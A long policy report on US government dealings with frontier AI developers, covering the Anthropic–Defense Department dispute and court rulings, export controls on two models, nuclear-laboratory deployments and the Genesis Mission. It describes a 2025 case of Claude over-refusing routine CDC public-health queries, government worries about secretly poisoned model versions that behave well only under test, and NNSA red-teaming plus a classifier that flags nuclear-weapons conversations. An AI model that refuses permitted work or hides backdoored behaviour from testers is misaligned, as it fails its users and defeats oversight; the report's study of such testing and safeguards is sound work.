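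Gold Eagle depends on frontier models as well as companies' reports. The order directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that withdrew its model would therefore also affect defenders outside the federal government.

### Memorandum 11 and the White House Accord

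The 30-day review gives government testers early access to a model but does little for an intelligence analyst or weapons scientist who wants to use the model in daily work. President Trump addressed that need on June 5 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies must also make sure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law.

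The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. This could involve sharing threat intelligence or running joint tests, which a developer would find hard to buy. But neither the memorandum nor the order can make a company sell to an agency.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with AI companies on September 29, is another set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House set deadlines for some of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

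The auditors could examine how a company runs itself between model releases, which the order leaves out. They may not be independent, however, because a company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one unless the government limits the choice or sees the findings.

### The contract terms Anthropic would not accept

When Anthropic joined these commitments, it was still in court against the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The fullest public account of how the dispute began is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side contested.

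Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Three other American AI companies received similar contracts.

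Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, monitors their use with software, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

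In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI allows uses that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing rules.

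Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the opposite view. On January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for buying the department's AI. He told Amodei in February that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department had other suppliers who did not raise them and would never have a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on a supplier's answer during an operation.

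Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments, not software companies, should decide how to defend the country, and soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do. But a manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the customer does, and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which would have settled the dispute, though the department would have lost the model.

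### The orders against the company

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He made two threats that were hard to reconcile. The department might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it as a danger to national security, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

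The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed up to six months for agencies that relied on it more, such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on doing business with the company.

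Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum by Michael dated the day before. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the orders, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

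On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email became some of Anthropic's best evidence in court.

### Agencies and laboratories that lost access

The President's order affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and removed the company from its government-wide contracts. OPM and the Treasury cut off access to the models, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block access with a firewall. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. NASA ended at least some of its access.

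The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, went further by telling its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sending the company stop-work orders. Scientists whose projects relied on Claude therefore had to stop at least the parts that used it because of a contract dispute in another department.

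The government-wide ban lasted 27 days. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation before the ban, and GSA put Anthropic back on its platform and contracts. The injunction allowed agencies to return to Claude but did not require it. Some customers had already left. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

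Losing access to a model for a month can disrupt research more than routine work such as summarising documents. Another company's model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a team that switches halfway through an experiment may have to repeat the first half.

Researchers can also lose access to some of a model's capabilities without any political dispute. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Safeguards meant for the general public may treat a public health agency's routine questions about dangerous diseases as suspicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government later cited the incident against the company, but Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the fix.

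Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking more from Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations its new Mythos model for cyber defence. Ten days later the White House held talks with Amodei that Anthropic described as constructive. News outlets reported at about that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic's products a security risk a few weeks earlier.

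### Two laws and two courts

The Defense Department had used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law guards against | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Manipulation of a product, including to deny its function |
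| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | The government won, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, because openly insisting on a contract term is very different from secretly sabotaging a product. The department had broken its own regulations too, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

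The government's explanation had also changed. Michael first told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Uncontested evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or disable a model after delivering it to the department's systems. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic might have secretly "poisoned".

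Anthropic lost on some points. Judge Lin rejected its claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, on whether they had made a final decision to drop the company. She also stressed that the Defense Department remained free to choose another supplier.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the department's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well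 but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

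Both courts could accept that Anthropic had no remote off switch. They disagreed about the danger from the next version of the model. Judge Lin noted that the department and its contractors test every new version before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why this was not enough. Testing can miss faults that testers don't think to look for, and a model could behave normally in tests but badly in a rare situation. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's "black box" model, so the argument applies equally to the companies that replace Anthropic.

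That left the department's distrust of this particular supplier. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, made a better case for that distrust than the memorandum did. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. That concern justifies buying from another supplier, but it does little to justify treating the company as a saboteur or stopping the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from using its products.

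The appeals court's decision stands for now, so the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies may use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

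### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June the government used a different power, export controls, to take two Anthropic models off the market. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

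Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Many companies and laboratories employ foreign nationals, and an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models. The cyber defenders whom Mythos 5 was meant to help also had no access to it during those 18 days.

Some analysts thought that keeping a powerful hacking tool from the Chinese government was a legitimate aim. Others objected that outsiders could not tell how the Commerce Department had decided to lift the controls. The suspension reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology.

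The President signed the executive order, which promised no compulsory licensing, on June 2. Ten days later another part of the government took two models out of use without needing a licensing requirement. A developer deciding whether to show the NSA an unreleased model now has to consider that a frightening test result could lead to an export control. That gives it a reason to cooperate, since it may learn about objections before release, but also a reason to reveal as little as it can.

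### Outside assessors from federal research centers

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The Anthropic case strengthens this objection because the NSA belongs to a department that was fighting Anthropic in court. A developer in that position could reasonably wonder whether the NSA would judge its model on the evidence alone.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department choose which FFRDCs act as outside assessors. Besides Lincoln Laboratory, it suggests a security engineering center run by the nonprofit MITRE, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have experience in AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies involved. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP.

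The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This is the easier half of the proposal, because NIST could list functions such as running a power grid without revealing the classified benchmark. A water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a defensive tool, and could ask why if it was rejected.

The time an assessor would add depends on what it assessed. If a center had to repeat the NSA's tests on every model, it would use up much of the 30 days or delay the release. CAISI's unclassified evaluation of GLM-5.2 took 22 days. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task the best models can handle grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so a developer in a close race would notice a month's delay, as would defenders waiting for the model.

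The centers could instead check the benchmark before any model arrives. They could look for faulty questions, see whether two teams running the same test get the same score, and judge whether the threshold separates dangerous models from useful ones. This work would not count against a developer's 30 days. A center would then need to examine a model only if its score was close to the threshold or its developer disputed the result. That would provide most of the independence the Federation wants with much less delay.

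The centers would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already pays them. An Energy Department laboratory would be outside the NSA's chain of command, but the Energy Department also uses commercial models heavily and told its weapons researchers to pause their work with Claude. Lawmakers could improve this by letting the developer choose from a list of approved centers or sending disputed results to centers with different sponsors. Publishing how often assessors disagreed with the NSA would also help, even if the reasons stayed secret.

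### What each side can withhold

A developer can refuse to show the government an unreleased model. It can also limit its cooperation, for example by supplying only a version with safeguards, offering a week of access instead of 30 days, or giving testers little help from its engineers. After release, it can restrict what customers do with the model, decline a contract, or stop supplying new versions. It usually cannot take back a model it has already installed on a classified network, as the evidence about Claude Gov showed.

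The government can withhold contracts, security clearances, places on classified networks, and its knowledge of threats. It can also withhold its test results, since the order requires agencies to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Its direct spending gave it limited power over Anthropic. The company's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February and passed $47 billion in May, while the Defense Department's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

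The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the orders took full effect. Few smaller developers could survive such a loss. When the government can threaten a developer this way, the developer may hand over its model to a voluntary system out of fear and then share as little as possible about the model's weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

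### Several suppliers or open weights

The Defense Department responded to the dispute partly by finding more suppliers. The Congressional Research Service reports that by May 1 the department had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. With several models already approved and connected, researchers who lose one can move to another in days instead of waiting months for a new authority to operate.

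Having several suppliers costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Staff must learn and test each model, and security officials must approve each service. Software an agency built around one model may work badly with another. The Defense Department allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which gives some idea of the work involved.

Competition also strengthens the department's position in negotiations. If eight companies will accept any lawful use, the ninth has little chance of keeping its restrictions. Whether that is good depends on how sensible the restrictions were. If every supplier learns from Anthropic's experience to keep quiet about what its model does badly, an agency may lose a useful warning.

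Having more suppliers does not help with pre-release testing. A researcher can use Gemini to summarise reports when Claude is unavailable, but testing whether an unreleased Claude model can break into a power company's network requires that model. The government therefore needs every leading developer to cooperate on testing, because the others cannot fill the gap left by a dispute with one.

Models with public weights avoid some of these problems. Once an agency has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them, see the agency's prompts or raise the price. Researchers can keep using the same version for years, which makes experiments easier to repeat, and they can retrain it on classified data. But the licence may contain restrictions, and the agency needs its own computing hardware and staff to run the model.

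The main drawback is that these models are weaker. GLM-5.2, probably the best of them in July, was about six months behind OpenAI's models by CAISI's measure. It is also Chinese, and GSA's draft contract clause would have restricted agencies to American AI systems. An American model with public weights would probably have been further behind. A weaker model may be acceptable for sorting documents or studying how models work internally, but less so for finding software flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

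Open weights also do not remove the dependence that worried Judge Katsas. Claude Gov was already a fixed copy that Anthropic could not alter, but the department would soon want a better model. An agency using open weights will want a better model too, and the developer may decide not to publish it. A downloaded model is most useful as a backup that an agency has already tested and approved and can run on its own machines if a contract ends suddenly. With such a backup, weapons scientists could have continued at least some of their work in March 2026, though with a less capable model.

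## Commercial models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic know how to build frontier models, but they do not have the government's secret knowledge of nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has that knowledge and oversees three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have cleared scientists and computers on classified networks. In most federal dealings with AI companies, the agency needs the company's knowledge much more than the company needs the agency's, but here the need was more equal.

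### An OpenAI model on Venado

Los Alamos and OpenAI had worked together before the laboratory installed one of the company's models. In July 2024 they began a joint project on the safe use of AI in biology. According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, the laboratory published a report that October on o1-preview, the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on the Venado supercomputer.

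Venado, which opened in April 2024, has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU. It spent its first year on open scientific work, such as predicting when materials will fail. Los Alamos then moved the whole machine to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, who leads simulation and computing there, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) that this had always been the plan. On August 28, 2025, seven months after the agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model. NNSA (2025) named only the model family, the o-series, in its own announcement.

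Los Alamos said researchers at the three laboratories would use the machine to study subjects including plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats. NNSA's acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was already using its computing power and AI to analyse diagnostic data, design better experiments and run its facilities better. The announcement gave no results from OpenAI's model, and because much of the work is secret, outsiders may never learn how well it performs.

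When Los Alamos announced the launch, it did not explain who controlled the model's weights or what OpenAI could see. The model runs on Venado's chips, so a working copy of the weights must be on a government machine, which the laboratory's contractor, Triad National Security, looks after. A classified network is closed to the public internet, so OpenAI should be unable to read the scientists' prompts from its offices or switch the model off remotely. Anthropic was in the same position with Claude Gov. A cleared OpenAI employee working inside the laboratory might see more.

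Although Los Alamos has the weights, OpenAI presumably still owns the model, and its terms may or may not let the laboratory retrain it or examine how it works. If they do not, the scientists gain a useful tool and experience running it, but learn little about how OpenAI made it.

The arrangement required OpenAI to leave a copy of its model, a valuable piece of intellectual property, on a computer it did not own. A weapons laboratory is one of the few customers with better physical security than most AI companies, which probably made this easier to accept. Few civilian agencies could offer the same protection, or a supercomputer large enough to serve the model to three laboratories.

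The isolation also delays access to new models, because somebody has to carry each new version into a classified network and get it approved. Customers of an online service get a new model when the developer releases it.

On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced another route to classified computing, a cloud service built with Amazon Web Services for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. The service is the first cloud that NNSA has authorised for such data across its enterprise, and it connects laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts. NNSA plans to run its first Genesis Mission work there. A shared cloud could mean that each site does not have to install its own copy of a model, though NNSA did not name any commercial AI model in the announcement.

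### A filter for nuclear conversations

Anthropic began working with NNSA to find out whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company could not reliably grade Claude's answers on its own because the correct answers are secret.

Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by trying to get dangerous information out of them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the staff worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic reached through its existing partnership with Amazon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The specialists could use what they knew to write questions and judge answers without typing any of it into a commercial website.

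After a year of this, the two sides began building a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter. The steps were as follows:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
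2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to hand over classified material, and Anthropic did not have to show the government what its customers had typed. The government's specialists could mark an answer as wrong without explaining the secret reason. This approach has limits. A list fit for uncleared readers may leave out some of the most telling signs, and a specialist who labels a very specific question as harmful reveals a little information.

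Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and errors made up 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of exactly 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful prompts and only 81 harmless ones. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful prompts. With no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% or 4%.

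That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose 100 in a million such conversations are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to check more than a hundred flagged conversations for each dangerous one. The 96% accuracy figure, repeated in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and by other outlets, is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use.

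The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well on real traffic, but its account includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate from actual use.

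NNSA could not easily check that conclusion. It approved the labels on the test prompts, but Anthropic built the classifier and, unlike NNSA, sees the traffic. This arrangement is weaker than an independent evaluation but better than having a company design a filter by guessing what the government considers dangerous.

About 16 months after testing began, the government had a safeguard on a widely used product, and its staff had spent much of that time learning how a frontier model behaves under attack. Anthropic also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. When Anthropic announced its part in the Genesis Mission, it cited the classifier as an earlier joint project. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would need the agency's specialists to judge whether the list of warning signs was still right for newer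 models.

### Claude and other models at Livermore

Livermore started with a much broader aim of giving everyone at the laboratory an AI assistant. In July 2025, after a pilot, Anthropic announced that it would make Claude for Enterprise available to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. The company described uses ranging from fusion research to analyzing releases of radioactive or chemical material.

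Anthropic announced access to Claude but did not report how many employees used it, how often it was right or how much time it saved. It said teams might share ideas across classified and unclassified projects, but the service was not for classified information. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab*, Livermore was then still waiting for a version with FedRAMP High approval, the strictest level for unclassified data.

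In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) says that more than 3,200 employees attended a day of AI demonstrations in March 2025 and that "process improvements" returned a million hours to the workforce in fiscal 2025. Those improvements covered everything from travel to shipping, and the laboratory does not separate out AI's share of the saving. In one of its more concrete examples, specialists are using AI to track and link the information in a 1,400-page safety document for the buildings where staff handle plutonium. The laboratory has not yet reported a saving from this. A saving of about 5,300 hours a year at the same buildings came from a change in procedures.

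By April 2026 Livermore had arranged its models by the sensitivity of the data. Westlund (2026), in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, described the choices that the laboratory's computing centre offers:

| Kind of model | Data or network | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models with FedRAMP High approval | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | The laboratory provides $500 a year per user |
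| Models with public weights that the centre runs itself | Unclassified networks and the secure computing facility | Free |
| Models that users install themselves on the centre's machines | Not specified | Not specified |

Livermore had therefore obtained commercial models for its more sensitive unclassified work, while its computing centre relied on models with public weights for secret work. Its weapons scientists could also use OpenAI's model on Venado. This mix gives the laboratory some protection against a ban like the February order against Anthropic. That order left Livermore and other laboratories and agencies with what Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) called a "Claude problem". According to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), in March the Energy Department was reviewing every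 contract for Anthropic's technology and every use of it.

The way people use the models has also changed. On July 10, 2026, nearly 100 people from Livermore joined colleagues from other Energy Department sites for a clinic on coding agents, which can open files, write programs and run them. In one exercise, participants built an agent to find bent or broken struts in X-ray scans of 3D-printed materials and could compare its output with a known correct answer. Magi Yassa, a materials scientist, hoped that such tools could sort the more than 1,000 microscope images from one of her projects (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two chip companies were on the clinic's industry panel. By December the department was deploying agents across its laboratories, according to Darío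 Gil, its undersecretary for science (Dille, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, 2026).

### The AI Jam

The laboratories have also tested what the models can do for science. On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 researchers at nine Energy Department laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own problems, in an event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Nearly 250 of them were from Los Alamos and Sandia, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week.

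OpenAI counted more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. That is about 13 prompts per scientist and five per question, enough for a short conversation about each problem but not for a research project. The counts do not show how often the models were right. At the event, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hoped that AI would make scientists 10 or 100 times more effective, but nothing measured that day could confirm this. The organisers were more modest, calling the results a "first-pass proxy" for the models' possible effect on science (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025).

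A smaller session at Argonne, an Energy Department science laboratory, had produced more informative results. On November 1, 2024, researchers there held 180 conversations with o1-preview and rated it from 1 to 5 on criteria such as novelty and productivity. *EAIRA* (2025), a paper on testing AI models as research assistants, reports that only 21% thought it offered notably novel solutions. The ratings did not show which scientific skills the model was good or bad at. The team then selected 125 conversations about problems that needed PhD-level knowledge and tried out a method for analysing their transcripts.

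Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) set out the rules for the larger event. Scientists recorded their prompts, the models' answers and their own comments. Laboratory leaders removed anything sensitive, and the companies could then ask for further removals. Both the laboratories and the companies could use the final collection for research and for training models.

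Thousands of hard problems, with comments from the scientists who understand them, are valuable to a developer. The laboratories got early experience with the models and a collection of realistic problems for testing later ones. But the companies had to review any publication based on the collection for a certain period, and nobody could link a published result to a named model unless all the participating companies agreed. One company with a poor result could therefore keep the comparison from the public and from other agencies deciding which model to buy.

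Los Alamos has since built its own test. A large group of its scientists wrote questions about inertial confinement fusion, which uses powerful lasers or other drivers to compress fuel until it fuses. The laboratory's researchers used the questions to assess language models in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), and other researchers can request them. A narrow test like this is less impressive than a gathering of 1,500 people but more useful to an agency, because the agency can run the same questions on every new model and see what has improved.

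### Conditions for a similar exchange elsewhere

NNSA's specialists already had clearances, so they avoided the months of waiting that a new agency team would have faced before starting work. Even so, the classifier took more than a year. The secure environment mattered most during the red-teaming, when the prompts themselves could have revealed secrets. Building the classifier afterwards did not require a supercomputer like Venado, or even a classified machine at Anthropic, because NNSA had put its advice into a form the company could read.

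The narrowness of the task was just as important. NNSA had to sort conversations into two groups, and discussions of power stations or cancer treatment usually look different from attempts to design a weapon. Livermore's laboratory-wide assistant had no single purpose, which is partly why its results are much harder to judge.

Chemistry questions are harder to classify than nuclear ones. Those in Scale AI's DualChem test had both legitimate and dangerous uses, so a specialist could not have labelled each one just harmful or harmless. Biology has the same difficulty, and much of its dangerous knowledge is in published papers and university laboratories. No single agency has the authority over biology that NNSA has over nuclear weapons. A filter that blocked too much would also hinder legitimate users, as the CDC found with the ordinary version of Claude.

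In cybersecurity, the government has secure machines and cleared specialists, particularly at the NSA. But an engineer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask for nearly the same code, so a classifier would need information about the user as well as the request.

Similar work could be easier in some fields without secret laboratories. An agency that investigates consumer fraud knows from complaints how swindlers approach their victims, and it could give a developer a list of warning signs without needing a classified network or a separate version for people without clearances. It would still need staff who could spend months testing a model and correcting the developer's labels. The weapons laboratories had plenty of people who knew the subject that well, but many agencies would have to hire such experts or take them off other work.

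## The Genesis Mission: national laboratories in partnership with companies

Through the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department is trying to bring companies into the work of all 17 national laboratories at once, whereas the nuclear weapons laboratories made their arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic one project at a time. President Trump launched the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, with the goal of doubling US scientific productivity in ten years. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this goal "audacious". By October 2026 the department had selected almost 300 projects, and companies had pledged tools and computing that they valued at more than $2 billion. Most of the projects were a few months old, so there is much more evidence about the partnerships than about scientific results.

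### What the order asked for

The order directs the department to build a national platform for research with AI. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* lists the platform's parts as datasets, AI models, supercomputers and autonomous laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human help. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee leads work on the American Science Cloud, a new service that is supposed to connect these parts. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at ORNL, told GovCIO Media that the data, computers and models a scientist needs are often at different laboratories.

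The order also directs Energy Secretary Chris Wright to "establish mechanisms for agency collaboration with external partners" that have AI, data, computing power or scientific knowledge, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The mechanisms include standard partnership agreements, which could spare each laboratory from negotiating its own. The order also calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, according to the American Institute of Physics.

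The first funding went mainly to the department's own laboratories. In December 2025, DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported that Argonne received $30 million of this for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which supports small pilot teams.

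### How outsiders join

Companies first joined the mission by signing memoranda of understanding (MOUs). By December 18, twenty-four organisations had signed one, including the main American AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. The Department of Energy said each had either answered a public request for information or already had a related project with the department or its laboratories.

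For some signers, the MOU added little to an existing relationship. Amazon Web Services, for example, was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory. Others were newcomers, such as Radical AI, a New York company that uses robots and AI to run experiments. It had no active project with the department, and its chief executive said it "went back and forth" over the MOU's wording, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Because an MOU commits neither side to much, the number of signers shows how many companies were interested but not how much work they had agreed to do.

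In February 2026 the department added a membership body, the Genesis Mission Consortium. It is run by TechWerx, which is operated by the nonprofit RTI International. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a single point of contact that introduces possible partners and tells them about funding. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. By July its members included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, along with all 17 laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. The department did not open it to universities until that month.

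In March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293 million in research funding through a separate competition, which was also open to non-members. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two sizes of award. A Phase I award gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to find out whether AI improves a particular piece of research. A Phase II award normally gives a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years.

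Small teams needed partners from at least two of three groups: the department's laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. Large teams had to include a laboratory and a company, and were encouraged to include a university.

The department expected the companies in a project to receive, together, up to 20% of the requested budget. Each company doing research also had to cover at least 20% of the cost of its part, and for demonstrations and commercial applications the partners had to cover half of the total. A company could take part without funding, but it then counted as one of the required partners only if it contributed ideas. Firms that joined on these terms presumably wanted something other than the grant, such as contact with laboratory scientists, access to data or a future customer.

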